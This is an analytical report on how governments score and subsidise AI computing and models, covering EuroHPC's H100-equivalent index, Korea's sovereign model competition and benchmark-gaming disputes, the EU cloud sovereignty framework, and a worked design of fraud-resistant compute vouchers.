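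Some of the preset scores are hard to explain. Nvidia's B300 scores 3.02, less than the older B200 at 3.20, while the GB300 system, which uses the same generation of chip as the B300, scores 4.55. A bidder needs 8,279 B300s to reach 25,000 H100-equivalents but only 5,495 chips in GB300 racks. Better cooling may let the rack version run faster, but the 50% gap in scores gives bidders a strong reason to choose it whether or not their customers would notice a difference in performance. EuroHPC JU calls the list of scores indicative, but bidders must accept the method as binding and cannot contest its results.

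### From the score to the ranking

The index score affects much more than eligibility. In the final ranking, half the points depend on the project's technical quality, likely impact and finances. A quarter depend on its scale and services, and the other quarter on price. The number of H100-equivalents decides up to 12.5 points out of 100 for scale and is also part of the calculation for the 25 price points. (How scores of this kind affect other public purchases, such as the EU's scoring of cloud services, is a separate question.)

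Lot 1 bids are scored on scale, with the fewest points at the minimum capacity and the most at 50,000 H100-equivalents in the first phase and 100,000 after expansion. Promising 100,000 instead of 75,000 after expansion adds five points to the final score. The EU has not yet secured the money for the expansion, so a bidder can gain from a promise that may never be tested. Evaluators must reject plans that do not credibly reach the minimum, but they will find it harder to judge whether a bidder could deliver 100,000 rather than 75,000.

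To score price, EuroHPC JU divides the hourly price of a chip by its index score. The bid with the lowest adjusted price receives 100 points, and the others receive proportionally fewer. If two bidders each charge €2 an hour, one for an H100 and the other for the hypothetical chip with 4-bit arithmetic, the bidder whose chip has the higher index score receives more points.

| | H100 | Chip with 4-bit arithmetic |
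|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | €2.00 | €2.00 |
| Index score | 1.00 | 1.82 |
| Price per H100-equivalent hour | €2.00 | €1.10 |
| Price points out of 100 | 55 | 100 |
| Points in the final ranking | 13.8 | 25 |

The second bid gains 11 points in the final ranking, although a public researcher training a model in 16-bit would get the same work for the same money from either chip.

A consortium with several types of chip can also improve its price score by charging more per unit of performance for some chips than for others. Suppose it has 4,000 fast chips with a score of 7, at €14 an hour, and 10,000 slower ones with a score of 3, at €3 an hour. The fast chips cost €2 per H100-equivalent hour and the slow ones €1. EuroHPC JU's formula weights each chip's hourly price by the number installed and arrives at an average of €1.48 per H100-equivalent hour. If public users then mostly want the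 fast chips, the government pays close to €2. The average would be more accurate if EuroHPC JU weighted each price by the hours that public buyers expect to use.

A five-year contract also has to deal with falling prices. For later contracts, EuroHPC JU keeps 20% of the original price fixed and adjusts the other 80% for inflation and for the market price of renting AI chips. Suppose the original price is €2 per H100-equivalent hour, the inflation index rises 5%, and market prices fall 60%. The new price is

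€2 × (0.8 × 1.05 × 0.4 + 0.2) = €1.07,

while other customers would pay about €0.80. The fixed part protects lenders, who need to know that some revenue will survive a price war. It also means that the public buyers, who are supposed to receive a discount for committing early, could end up paying a third more than a customer who waited.

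## Scoring AI models and cloud services in public procurement

The European tender for AI data centres converts every chip into H100-equivalents before it awards points. A government choosing an AI model or cloud service has no common unit and has to weigh test results, expert opinions, user ratings and legal questions. It can average the scores, so that a strength in one area makes up for a weakness in another, or it can set a minimum score in an area that every bidder must reach whatever its other scores.

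South Korea chose which AI developers to support mainly by an average, but it also had a floor that it had not fully defined. The European Commission combined a floor with a weighted average when it bought cloud services.

### South Korea's tournament

In June 2025 the Korean government announced a competition to build a domestic foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that other organisations can adapt. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes its design. Fifteen consortia applied and the Ministry of Science and ICT picked five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. The ministry planned to judge them about every six months, drop one each time and move the loser's resources to the others until two remained.

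The main prize is computing power. For the first round, the government rented about 3,000 H100-equivalents from SK Telecom and Naver and lent them to the other three teams. By the second half of 2026, it was offering each remaining team about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for six months, at a cost of about 40 billion won (roughly $30 million) per team. The support is a subsidy rather than a purchase, but the ministry scored the teams much as an agency scores bids.

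In each round so far, benchmarks have been worth 40 points, a panel of ten outside experts 35 and user tests 25. Teams also had to meet an independence condition. According to Digital Today, the ministry's guidance asked for a domestic model whose developer had done everything from design to pre-training, not a foreign model that the developer had fine-tuned (adjusted with further training). Koreans called the required kind of development "from scratch".

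### Naver's borrowed encoders

Naver's model handled images and sound as well as text by using encoders, smaller networks that turn a picture or recording into numbers the language model can process. Naver had taken the weights of these encoders from Qwen, a family of open models made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

On 15 January 2026 the ministry eliminated two teams instead of one. NC AI had the lowest score. *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (Asia Business Daily, 2026) reported that Naver's score was high enough to continue, but the ministry ruled that its model was not independent. Officials explained that developers could use open-source designs but had to reset the weights to starting values and train them again on their own data.

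Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed ones played only a small part. The ministry did not consider this defence because it arrived after the evaluation. It also said that Naver had never asked beforehand whether it could use foreign encoders. Naver accepted the decision and did not apply for the place its exit had opened.

Naver disclosed the borrowed image encoder weights in its own technical report, so it did not commit fraud. It probably also gained few points from them. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* lists the subjects of the government's benchmark as maths, reasoning, long texts, reliability and safety, and an image encoder does little to improve scores in these.

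Whether Naver's use of Alibaba's encoders was gaming depends on the purpose of the independence condition. Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, told Digital Today that the right to modify and run the model is what matters. Naver met that standard, because Alibaba's licence placed no restrictions on the encoders and Alibaba could not switch them off. But the ministry wanted teams to gain experience of training, and Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung objected to "free-riding on someone else's training experience". If that was the purpose, using a borrowed encoder resembles the pump factory's use of an imported motor.

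An unclear definition is the stronger explanation. Naver had trained its language model itself, and the guidance did not make clear whether an attached component counted as part of "the model". Kan and colleagues say the government decided only after the teams had submitted their models that they could use foreign designs but had to train new weights even for auxiliary components. A careful company would have asked, but the ministry knew that developers commonly use external encoders and could easily have added a line about them to the call for proposals.

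### Defining where a model comes from

The clarified rule is still open to dispute because officials described it in two ways. In the briefing transcribed in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), they first said that independent developers must initialise the weights and then train them. Asked about encoders, they said the problem was that Naver had used the weights "in a frozen state", without updating them. A developer that briefly trained Alibaba's encoder further would satisfy the second version but break the first.

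The ministry said it would consider giving more points for more direct training, which would replace a pass-or-fail test with a sliding scale. That requires a measure of how much of a model is domestic, and the share of weights is a poor one. Suppose a foreign encoder supplies 1 billion of a model's 32 billion weights. The model is 97% domestic by this measure, but it cannot read an image without the encoder. The developer could also raise the percentage by making the language model larger. As with North American cars, a short list of components that must each qualify is harder to game than a share of the total.

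An evaluator can easily detect an unchanged copy of Alibaba's encoder, because its weights will match the published ones exactly. But a developer can also start from random weights and train them on text generated by a foreign model. The weights are then new, although much of what they encode came from abroad. Ryu's requirement that teams retrain on data they had secured independently might exclude this, but evaluators could detect it only from records of the training data. The expert panel read the teams' training logs, which helps.

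### The August round

The ministry gave the empty place to Motif Technologies, a start-up of about 30 people, and changed the benchmarks for the second round. In January, 10 of the 40 benchmark points had come from tests that the teams proposed for themselves, and LG and Upstage had both earned full marks on theirs. In the second round, 25 points came from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, and 15 from a benchmark by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a Korean public body.

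LG had led the January benchmarks with 33.6 points out of 40. On the outside index it came last, with 31 against Motif's 47 (서, 2026, *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두*). The index combines nine tests, from using software tools in a bank to reasoning about physics. The reversal may mean that LG's rivals improved faster, or that the January tests suited LG.

On 18 August the ministry eliminated Motif. It published only averages and gaps at first, then released the full scores nine days later, after Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed. Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*, gives them:

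| Criterion | Points available | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside index | 25 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 | 4.1 |
| NIA benchmark | 15 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 | 0.7 |
| Expert panel | 35 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 | 2.4 |
| 49 AI start-up heads | 15 | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 | 3.2 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
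| Total | 100 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 | |

### Why 35 points can count for less than 15

A criterion's nominal weight is the number of points available for it. Its effective weight, or influence on the ranking, depends on how much bidders' scores on it differ. If the experts had given every team 29 points, their scores would not have affected the ranking, however many points the ministry had assigned to the panel.

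The five gaps in the last column of the table, which add up to 12.3 points, roughly measure how much each component separated the teams. The expert panel has 35% of the nominal weight but accounts for 20% of that total, while the 49 start-up heads have 15% of the weight and account for 26%. The NIA benchmark also has 15% of the weight but accounts for only 6% of the total, because all four teams scored between 85% and 89% on it.

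Effective weights also depend on which teams compete. Motif's low ratings created most of the spread in the user tests. The user totals of the three surviving teams differ by only one point, so the same test and scale would have mattered much less without Motif. Officials therefore cannot determine effective weights from the rules before they see the bids, but they can estimate them by running the formula on an earlier round or on trial models.

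Several Korean commentators objected that the scoring compressed differences on the outside index. Han and Kim (2026) pointed out in *Second Round of Dokpamo* that Motif's lead over LG shrank from 16 points on the index to 4 in the final score. Index scores were converted proportionally, so 47.4 out of 100 became 11.9 out of 25. No model in the competition came close to 100, so none earned even half of the 25 points.

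The ministry could have converted the scores in other ways. In the table below, "best gets full marks" gives the top team all the points for a criterion and the others a proportional share, which is how the European tender scores price. "Best to worst" gives the top team all the points and the bottom team none.

| Conversion | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
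| As published | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 | Motif |
| Best gets full marks, outside index only | 80.3 | 80.2 | 77.6 | 78.9 | LG |
| Best gets full marks, every criterion | 93.1 | 92.7 | 90.3 | 89.7 | Motif |
| Best to worst, every criterion | 77.7 | 71.5 | 60.7 | 25.0 | Motif |

Stretching only the index would have saved Motif and eliminated LG. Treating all five criteria the same way would still have left Motif last, though in one case by just 0.6 points. So the critics were right that the conversion reduced Motif's lead, but that alone does not explain its elimination. The best-to-worst method can also exaggerate differences, turning a gap of 0.7 on the NIA benchmark into 15 points.

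### Were the user tests fair?

Motif lost to LG by 3.2 points overall and by 4.8 points across the two user tests. The ministry correctly said that the public's ratings had not affected the selection, since Motif would still have come last without them. If the ministry had dropped both user tests, however, LG would have come last.

Users knew which company had made each model, and Motif argued that people may rate a famous company's product more generously than an unknown start-up's. Both panels rated the models from 1 to 5, and Motif's average was nearly one point below LG's. Motif needed about 0.64 points more from both panels to overtake LG, so brand bias would have to explain about two-thirds of the gap to have kept Motif behind.

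That seems a lot. Upstage is also a start-up, and users gave it 18.1 points out of 25 against Motif's 14.1. But Upstage was better known by then. Each team also supplied its own website for its model, so users may have been rating the website as well. The ministry says it told users to judge the content and ignore the design, but people find that hard to do.

The expert panel gave 15 of its 35 points for wider impact and plans to contribute to the economy. Park (2026) notes in *Three-Way Race for the Top Spot* that the panel praised Upstage for linking its model to a web portal and working with a Korean chip maker, and concludes that the experts were largely judging business plans. Kan and colleagues think such criteria favour large companies. They were shocked that the competition eliminated what they call the best non-Chinese open model in the world.

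A ministry that wants Korean firms and agencies to use the model can reasonably score these things. Kim (2026) reports in *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses 'Fairness' of Dokpamo Evaluation* that the ministry had agreed the criteria with all four teams, none of which objected beforehand. That is a good defence of the procedure but a weaker defence of the formula, since a start-up that needs the chips is unlikely to refuse the terms, and nobody could know the effective weights in advance.

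Motif first accepted the result, then objected nine days later, though it ruled out joining the third round (유, 2026, *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은*). By November the ministry and the remaining teams were discussing whether to hide company and model names from evaluators (김, 2026, *독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토*). Hiding the names from only half the panel for one round would be even more useful, because comparing the two halves would show the size of the brand effect. A shared interface for all the models would address the problem with the websites.

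### Tuning a model to the test

Motif's high index score raised the opposite suspicion, that the company had tuned its model to the test, a practice the industry calls "benchmaxxing". *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야* (서, 2026) reports a claim that AfterQuery, an American data company, approached teams in the competition around July and offered data and methods that would raise their scores on particular benchmarks.

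The allegation concerned an offer to several teams and did not establish that Motif had bought anything. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate, and the company found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting, so officials left the issue out of the scoring. An industry source objected that Artificial Analysis sees only a model's answers, not its training data. The objection is fair. A tester can look for signs of memorised answers, such as a sharp drop in scores when the questions change slightly, but training on thousands of similar tasks may leave no such signs.

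If a company trains its model on bank-software tasks and the model becomes better at bank software, the buyer benefits. Such practice becomes gaming when the skill does not extend beyond the test. Motif's fourth place on the NIA benchmark is only weak evidence that this happened, because 0.7 points separated all four teams and the benchmark covers other subjects, including Korean and safety.

A case from outside Korea shows that an agency has to check the model as well as its score. In April 2025 Meta's model Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models and vote for the better one. Users were puzzled because the public model did not seem that good. A press report, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, explains that Meta may have entered a slightly different version optimised for conversation.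 An agency can prevent this by testing the exact version the developer must deliver under the contract and repeating part of the test after delivery.

LMArena also tested unreleased models for developers, which lets a company try many versions and release the best. If ten versions are equally good and each measured score has a random error of about 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes that this matters much. It argues that any sizeable gain has to come from a better model and that resubmitting the same model gives a score within the expected margin. But quality and luck can both raise the winning score, because picking the best of several versions selects for both. Allowing each bidder one official attempt removes the luck that comes from repeated tries.

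Epoch AI, a research group, reran GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, on leading models. OpenAI had reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%, well within the margin of error. None of the top models it checked scored significantly differently from the developer's own figure, so developers were reporting their scores honestly on this test. The rerun could not show whether they had trained their models on similar questions, since a model tuned that way would score equally well in either test.

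The companies that survived the August round want the third round to give benchmarks less weight. One said that a company could raise even a small model's score by concentrating on a particular test. All of them scored below Motif on the index, so they have an interest in arguing this. In *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026), the academic Lee Seung-hyun suggested using such an index only as a pass-or-fail test or for 20% to 30% of the total score. He argued that a higher weight would mean optimising the national budget for a foreign leaderboard. He also wanted usability measured by reproducible figures such as response time and running cost.

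### The EU's floor and score for cloud services

The European Commission faced a similar problem when it wanted cloud services that foreign governments and companies could not control. Its October 2025 tender used the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025), which divides sovereignty into eight objectives and gives each a weight. For each objective, officials place the bidder at one of five levels:

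| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| 0 | Companies outside the EU have exclusive control, under foreign law |
| 1 | EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce |
| 2 | EU law is enforceable, but the service depends materially on non-EU suppliers |
| 3 | Non-EU companies have only marginal control |
| 4 | The EU has complete control, with no critical foreign dependency |

A bidder's overall level is its lowest on any objective. The buyer sets a minimum level and rejects every bid below it. Among the bids that remain, a weighted sovereignty score counts as part of the mark for quality:

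score = sum over the eight objectives of (points earned ÷ maximum points) × weight.

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* explains that the score and the level come from the same questionnaire. The score uses all the answers, while the level concentrates on critical services, such as computing, storage and security.

Two hypothetical bidders show how the results can differ. Bidder A is a European company that runs licensed American cloud software. It has a large security team, many certificates and excellent environmental reports. Bidder B writes its own software but is smaller and less polished.

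| Objective | Weight | A: points earned | A: level | B: points earned | B: level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic (ownership, financing) | 15% | 70% | 2 | 85% | 3 |
| Legal | 10% | 75% | 2 | 90% | 3 |
| Data and AI | 10% | 90% | 3 | 70% | 3 |
| Operations | 15% | 85% | 3 | 65% | 3 |
| Supply chain | 20% | 50% | 2 | 65% | 3 |
| Technology | 15% | 55% | 2 | 75% | 3 |
| Security and compliance | 10% | 95% | 3 | 60% | 3 |
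| Environment | 5% | 90% | 3 | 40% | 3 |
| Result | 100% | 72.0 | 2 | 70.8 | 3 |

B is almost ten points ahead on the strategic, legal, supply-chain and technology objectives, which most directly measure foreign dependence. A is eleven points ahead on the other four, so its total is higher. If the minimum is level 2, both bids qualify and A has the better sovereignty score. If it is level 3, officials reject A without comparing the scores. If it is level 4, they reject both.

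Under the guidance, a level 2 service keeps running if its foreign supplier cuts it off, but it may lose updates and security patches. At level 3, the provider must guarantee full continuity. Averaging the scores lets good environmental reporting offset the possible loss of security patches, even though it does nothing to keep the service secure. B could also overtake A by raising its environmental mark from 40% to 70%, which would add 1.5 points without making B any more independent.

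Effective weights can differ from nominal weights here too. Supply chain has the largest nominal weight, 20%, but if every bidder buys the same American-designed chips and scores between 50% and 55%, the criterion separates them by at most one point. An environmental criterion with a 5% weight separates A from B by 2.5 points.

### The April 2026 award

The European Commission set the minimum at level 2. In April 2026 it awarded contracts worth a total of €180 million to four providers. It placed three of them at level 3: the German company STACKIT, the French company Scaleway, and a partnership of Post Telecom, OVHcloud and CleverCloud. The fourth, a group led by the Belgian telecoms company Proximus, reached level 2. The group uses services from S3NS, a joint venture between the French defence company Thales and Google Cloud.

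The Next Web (2026) called the inclusion of S3NS the most politically significant part of the award because the service depends on American technology. The Commission answered that foreign technology can meet the minimum if European companies operate it under strict conditions. CISPE, an association of European cloud providers, had criticised the framework in 2025 for combining very different objectives in a weighted average, which it feared would favour large foreign providers.

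The example of A and B supports that criticism of the average, but the actual award depended at least as much on the minimum level. A minimum of level 3 would have excluded Proximus whatever its score. The Commission would then have had three suppliers instead of four, and it wanted several to avoid depending on any one of them. It can also use a level 2 provider, because the framework lets officials decide from the levels which systems they may place with which provider. They can therefore keep the most sensitive systems off a service that might lose its updates. This answers much of the objection, provided that departments follow the restriction after the contract starts.

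On 1 June the European Commission published *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026), with a calculator, in response to what it called many inquiries. The guidance explains that the framework produces two separate results, a level and a score built from 48 criteria, and that the level prevails over the score. It lets other public buyers change the points for each answer.

The guidance also acknowledges two weaknesses. First, level 4 is out of reach for now because Europe depends on foreign chips and hardware, and relaxing its requirements would help officials tell the better providers apart. Second, the assessment relies on bidders' own declarations, which took a great deal of work to check. The Commission plans to standardise the questions and the evidence. Bidders have the same incentive to exaggerate their answers as a factory has to overstate its domestic content, especially where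 one answer decides whether they reach level 2.

### When to average and when to set a floor

Averaging scores makes sense when strength in one quality can make up for weakness in another. For example, a slightly slower model may be the better purchase if it is much cheaper to run. A minimum score is better for a failure that nothing else can make up for, such as a supplier being able to cut off a ministry's software. It also removes the incentive to offset that failure with easy points elsewhere, although bidders will concentrate on whatever gets them past the minimum.

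Choosing the minimum score is difficult. If the Korean ministry had followed Lee Seung-hyun's suggestion and used the outside index only as a pass-or-fail test, a minimum of 30 would have let all four teams through, and the remaining criteria would still have put Motif last. A minimum of 33 would have eliminated LG, and a minimum of 40 would have eliminated every team except Motif. Officials who choose the minimum after seeing the scores are in effect picking the winner, so they need to publish it before teams submit their models. They could base it on the score of the weakest model that already does the agency's work acceptably.

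A minimum score also needs a more precise definition than an average does. When ten experts disagree about how original a model is, their disagreement changes an average by a point or two, but under a pass-or-fail rule it can decide whether the model qualifies. The Commission published its five levels with the tender, and the later guidance describes in a sentence or two what levels 2, 3 and 4 require for most objectives. Korea's independence condition was similarly decisive, but Naver learned how it applied to encoders only when the ministry announced the results.

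## Drafting and testing a condition for subsidised AI computing: a worked example

A hypothetical agency has €100 million to widen access to AI computing for small firms and researchers. An accelerator comparable to an Nvidia H100 rents for €2 an hour, and running one that would otherwise stand idle costs its owner €0.20 an hour, mostly for electricity. The agency drafts three versions of its condition. Before choosing one, it works out the cheapest way a recipient could collect the money under each version without helping any small firm or researcher.

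### Draft one: paying for accelerators

Under the first draft, the agency pays data-centre operators €5,000 for each accelerator they install. The draft doesn't require the chips to run, so the cheapest way to qualify is to install old ones that other companies are throwing out. If an old chip costs €800 second-hand and €200 to put in a rack, the operator gains €4,000 on each one, and 20,000 of them would use up the budget.

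Counting H100-equivalents instead of chips would stop this, because an old chip with a score of 0.05 would earn €250, a quarter of what it cost to install. But an operator that had already ordered 20,000 H100-equivalents for one large customer could still claim the whole €100 million, with no added expense except the paperwork, and small firms would get no computing time. Choosing a different unit of capacity would not fix this, because the agency would still be paying for machines when it wants to help users.

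### Draft two: paying part of the bill

Under the second draft, the agency refunds 30% of what eligible users spend on renting accelerators. Shanghai set aside 600 million yuan (about $84 million) for vouchers on similar terms, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025).

Suppose one owner has two companies, a landlord with accelerators and a tenant that qualifies for the subsidy.

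| | Market price | Doubled price | No computing at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value of the computing | €10 million | €10 million | €0 |
| Invoice | €10 million | €20 million | €20 million |
| Agency pays 30% | €3 million | €6 million | €6 million |

Doubling the price costs the owner almost nothing, because the extra €10 million moves from one of its companies to the other. But tax can reduce the gain. If the landlord pays 25% tax on its profits and the tenant is making losses, the group owes an extra €2.5 million now and keeps only €0.5 million of the €3 million gain. An owner planning this would therefore choose a profitable tenant.

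Even the market-price invoice does not widen access, since the tenant could already use the group's machines. A 50% penalty, like China's for unfinished electric vehicles, would deter inflated invoices only if officials caught about two in three. Invoices totalling €333 million would use up the fund.

*Widespread Abuse Found in China's Consumer Goods Subsidies* (Caixin Global, 2025) reported that audits of China's trade-in subsidies for consumer goods found falsified transactions and manipulated prices. Excluding related companies would block the simplest version of this abuse, but unrelated companies can still arrange a secret refund, so the agency also has to stop basing its payment on the invoice alone.

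### Draft three: paying for metered use

Under the third draft, the agency pays 30% of the rent for accelerator hours that a small firm or researcher has already used. The supplier must be unrelated to the user, and the agency ignores any part of the price above a published reference price, here €2 an hour. It checks jobs at random and withholds a fifth of each payment for six months.

At the reference price, €10 million buys 5 million hours of computing, so the agency now pays €3 million whether the invoice for those hours is €10 million or €20 million. To collect another €3 million, the landlord would have to find an unrelated user and record another 5 million hours.

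An agency can find a reference price through a tender, as India did for AI computing. According to IndiaAI (2025), the government listed the lowest bidder for each type of chip first, and other bidders could join only by matching its price. The average price was ₹115 (about $1.30) an hour, according to a government answer in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament. An agency that has a separate price for each chip model does not have to convert chips into H100-equivalents, so a chip's 4-bit speed cannot inflate the subsidy.

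### What still gets through

A supplier with idle accelerators can pay a friendly user to keep them busy with meaningless calculations. Each hour costs the supplier €0.20 and brings in €0.60. The incentive to do this depends on the subsidy rate. The table assumes that anyone caught has to pay back twice the amount claimed.

| Share of rent the agency pays | Payment per hour | Gain from a pointless hour | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
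|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €0.20 | €0 | 0% |
| 30% | €0.60 | €0.40 | 33% |
| Two-thirds | €1.33 | €1.13 | 43% |

Canada's fund for small firms pays two-thirds of the cost of Canadian cloud computing, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Program Guide*. If it paid only 10%, firms would have little reason to cheat, but the subsidy would not help many of them.

If officials examine 5% of all jobs and recognise half of the pointless ones they see, they have a 78% chance of catching a user who ran 60 pointless jobs, but only a 22% chance of catching one who ran ten. Examining two jobs from every claim would give a 75% chance of catching either user, but would require many more checks.

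**Shell users.** A supplier can also invent its customers. In a 2026 *Liaowang* article on computing vouchers, republished by Huanqiu, officials in eastern China said that some firms open a local branch because of the subsidy, and that they struggle to judge whether such firms have any real substance. Suppose registering a company and finding someone to act as its director costs €3,000. If each user can claim up to €30,000, the supplier can run 50,000 hours through each shell company, spend €10,000 on electricity, and gain €17,000 on each.

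Limiting a new user's first claim to €6,000 would cut that gain to €1,000, and the supplier would lose €200 if the shell disappeared before the agency released the last fifth of the money. A fraudster could still make an honest first claim and cheat on the next, so officials should meet a user before approving a large claim.

A real user can resell subsidised computing. At a 30% subsidy, an hour costs the user €1.40, and it can sell that hour to a large company for €1.70. Each gains €0.30, and the agency has spent its €0.60 on a company it did not mean to help. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes sellers who pooled accounts holding free or start-up cloud credits and resold access to AI models far below the official price, in one case at 5% to 15% of it. Sellers can undercut the official price much further with free credits than with a 30% discount. Okta, which sells such products, recommends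 replacing permanent keys with login credentials that expire quickly. Its reasoning is sound, because a reseller needs access it can pass on.

Defining resale is harder, since a start-up that runs its own medical chatbot on subsidised chips also sells the result to customers. The agency can allow this and still ban the sale of raw computing, but officials will have to decide cases in between, such as a start-up that only puts its name on somebody else's model.

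### The cost to honest users

Shanghai requires detailed evidence for voucher claims. The template in the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026) has applicants list every job with its chip model, number of chips, and start and end times to the second. Applicants bring the original logs so that reviewers can look up any entry. They also need an auditor's report backed by contracts, invoices and bank records.

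The template's sample user rented 128 chips for 90 days, or 11,520 chip-days, and listed jobs that account for 10,190 of them (88%). Reviewers can check the list for consistency, because jobs running at the same time cannot hold more than 128 chips in total. But the list counts the time a job holds its chips, so a job that reserves 72 chips and barely uses them still counts in full.

If a claim like this costs a firm €5,000 in staff time and fees, the firm gains nothing until it rents more than about €16,700 of computing. With a first claim limited to €6,000, it could gain at most €1,000, the same as the shell company. This would deter the small firms the agency was set up to help. Delay has a similar effect. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) argues that India's scheme has made computing affordable, but that users now lose time to vetting instead.

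The UK government's *Guidance for General Grants Minimum Requirement Seven* (2022) requires "timely and proportionate" checks on government grants. Beijing's 2026 voucher rules make checks lighter by not requiring open-source developers to file claims. Officials choose the eligible projects, the cloud platforms supply the contracts and usage records, and the city pays the developers directly. The agency could use this method for claims up to €6,000 and keep audited logs for those above, say, €100,000. Platform records are weak evidence if the platform is part of the fraud, but the €6,000 limit caps the loss on each user.

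### A drafting procedure

1. State the purpose in a sentence that could turn out to be false. For this agency, it is that more small firms and researchers use AI accelerators than would have done so without the money. India's ministry hoped its phone scheme would raise value added but paid for sales, and it got the sales.

2. List the ways to fake the metric. Australia's Commonwealth Fraud Prevention Centre tells officials to "think like a fraudster" and to look for risks at all five stages of a grant. In Britain, Public Sector Fraud Authority's *Full Fraud Risk Assessment* recommends drawing out what staff know through workshops. For computing, a cloud engineer and an accountant would probably find more loopholes than another lawyer. Paying late does not make this step unnecessary, since Northern Ireland Audit Office's *Grant Fraud Risk Guide* includes false claims for payment in arrears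 among typical frauds.

3. Cost each method and compare it with the payment and with the cost of honest compliance. Driving an empty electric car for 20,000 km was profitable in China at the 2018 subsidy rates and unprofitable at the 2019 rates. The calculation should include every other subsidy for the same hours. If a city refunds 50% and the agency another 30%, the payment for a pointless hour rises to €1.60.

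4. Find a record held by someone who gains nothing from the claim. Import statistics from Turkey's trading partners revealed its overstated exports. For computing, the best candidate may be the data centre's electricity bill. If a chip and its cooling use about 1.2 kWh an hour, 5 million hours need 6 million kWh, and a supplier whose bill shows half of that has invented some of the hours. The bill will not expose pointless jobs, because they use electricity too.

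5. Define related parties. Beijing's city rules exclude any shareholding at all, any shared director or senior manager, and any agreement to share revenue or risk. A start-up would lose its subsidy there if its cloud provider's investment fund owned 1% of it. Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area's *经开区2025年下半年“算力券”办事指南*, a guide to one district's own vouchers, excludes only control or significant influence, which is fairer but leaves officials to decide what is significant. A limit of 10%, with smaller holdings disclosed, is a reasonable compromise, though some holdings of 9.9% will follow.

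6. Choose a slope or a threshold. The agency pays the same for every hour, because a bonus for reaching 80% utilisation would encourage pointless jobs at 78%, just as Japan's weight steps encouraged heavier cars. Eligibility needs a threshold, such as 250 employees. To stop a large company from qualifying through a small subsidiary, officials should count the whole group's staff.

7. Time the payment. Wisconsin paid Foxconn no tax credits under its first contract but could not take back the roads. Paying after use protects the agency in the same way, but a small firm may not be able to pay the full bill and wait. The supplier can deduct the 30% from the bill and claim it from the agency instead. It then has a reason to check its customers, and it owns assets that the agency can pursue if a customer vanishes.

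8. Fix a review date and the rule for changes before the first application. A trial round of €5 million, in which officials check every claim, would show which of the listed methods people actually use.

### Model clauses

The clauses below turn the third draft into contract language. A lawyer would need to fit them to local law.

| Subject | Clause |
|---|---|
| Payment | For each accelerator hour that an eligible user has used, the agency pays 30% of the price charged, excluding VAT, or 30% of the reference price for that chip, whichever is lower. It does not pay for storage or networking. |
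| Other support | Public support from all sources may not exceed 50% of the price. |
| Use | The user runs only the work described in its application. It may sell products that run on the computing, but not the computing itself or access to its account. |
| Related parties | The agency does not pay if the user or its owners and the supplier or its owners hold 10% or more of each other, share a director or senior manager, share revenue or risk, or can direct each other's decisions. Both report any change within 14 days. |
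| Refunds | The supplier may not return any part of the price to the user or to anyone connected with the user, in money or in kind. |
| Records | The supplier reports the chip model, number of chips, and start and end time of each job. The agency may compare these with the supplier's electricity bills. It does not collect the user's data, code or model weights. |
| Timing | The agency pays 80% within 30 days of receiving complete records, and 20% after six months unless a check is still open. |
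| Recovery | Whoever received money for hours that did not meet these terms repays it, whether or not anyone made a false statement. Anyone who broke the terms knowingly repays the whole claim and the same amount again. |

The use clause follows common commercial practice. Google, for example, limits its research credits to the work described in the application and bans cryptocurrency mining. The recovery clause goes further than India's rule for electric scooters because it applies even when the user has made no false statement. A user who makes an honest mistake would repay the money without a penalty.

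### When to revise the metric

A reference price goes out of date quickly. Suppose the market rent falls from €2 to €0.80 an hour, a 60% drop like the one for Chinese H100 servers from their peak. If the reference price stays at €2, a supplier can inflate its invoice as in the second draft, by charging €2, collecting €0.60 from the agency and secretly refunding part of the user's share. An honest claim would earn €0.24. If the agency lowered the reference price to €0.80, a pointless hour would gain only €0.04.

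The agency should therefore update the price list every quarter, and add new chip models to it, by a published method that leaves officials no discretion. But a user who has signed a one-year rental at €2 still owes €2 when the market falls, so the price list in force on the day the user signed should apply to that rental for up to 12 months.

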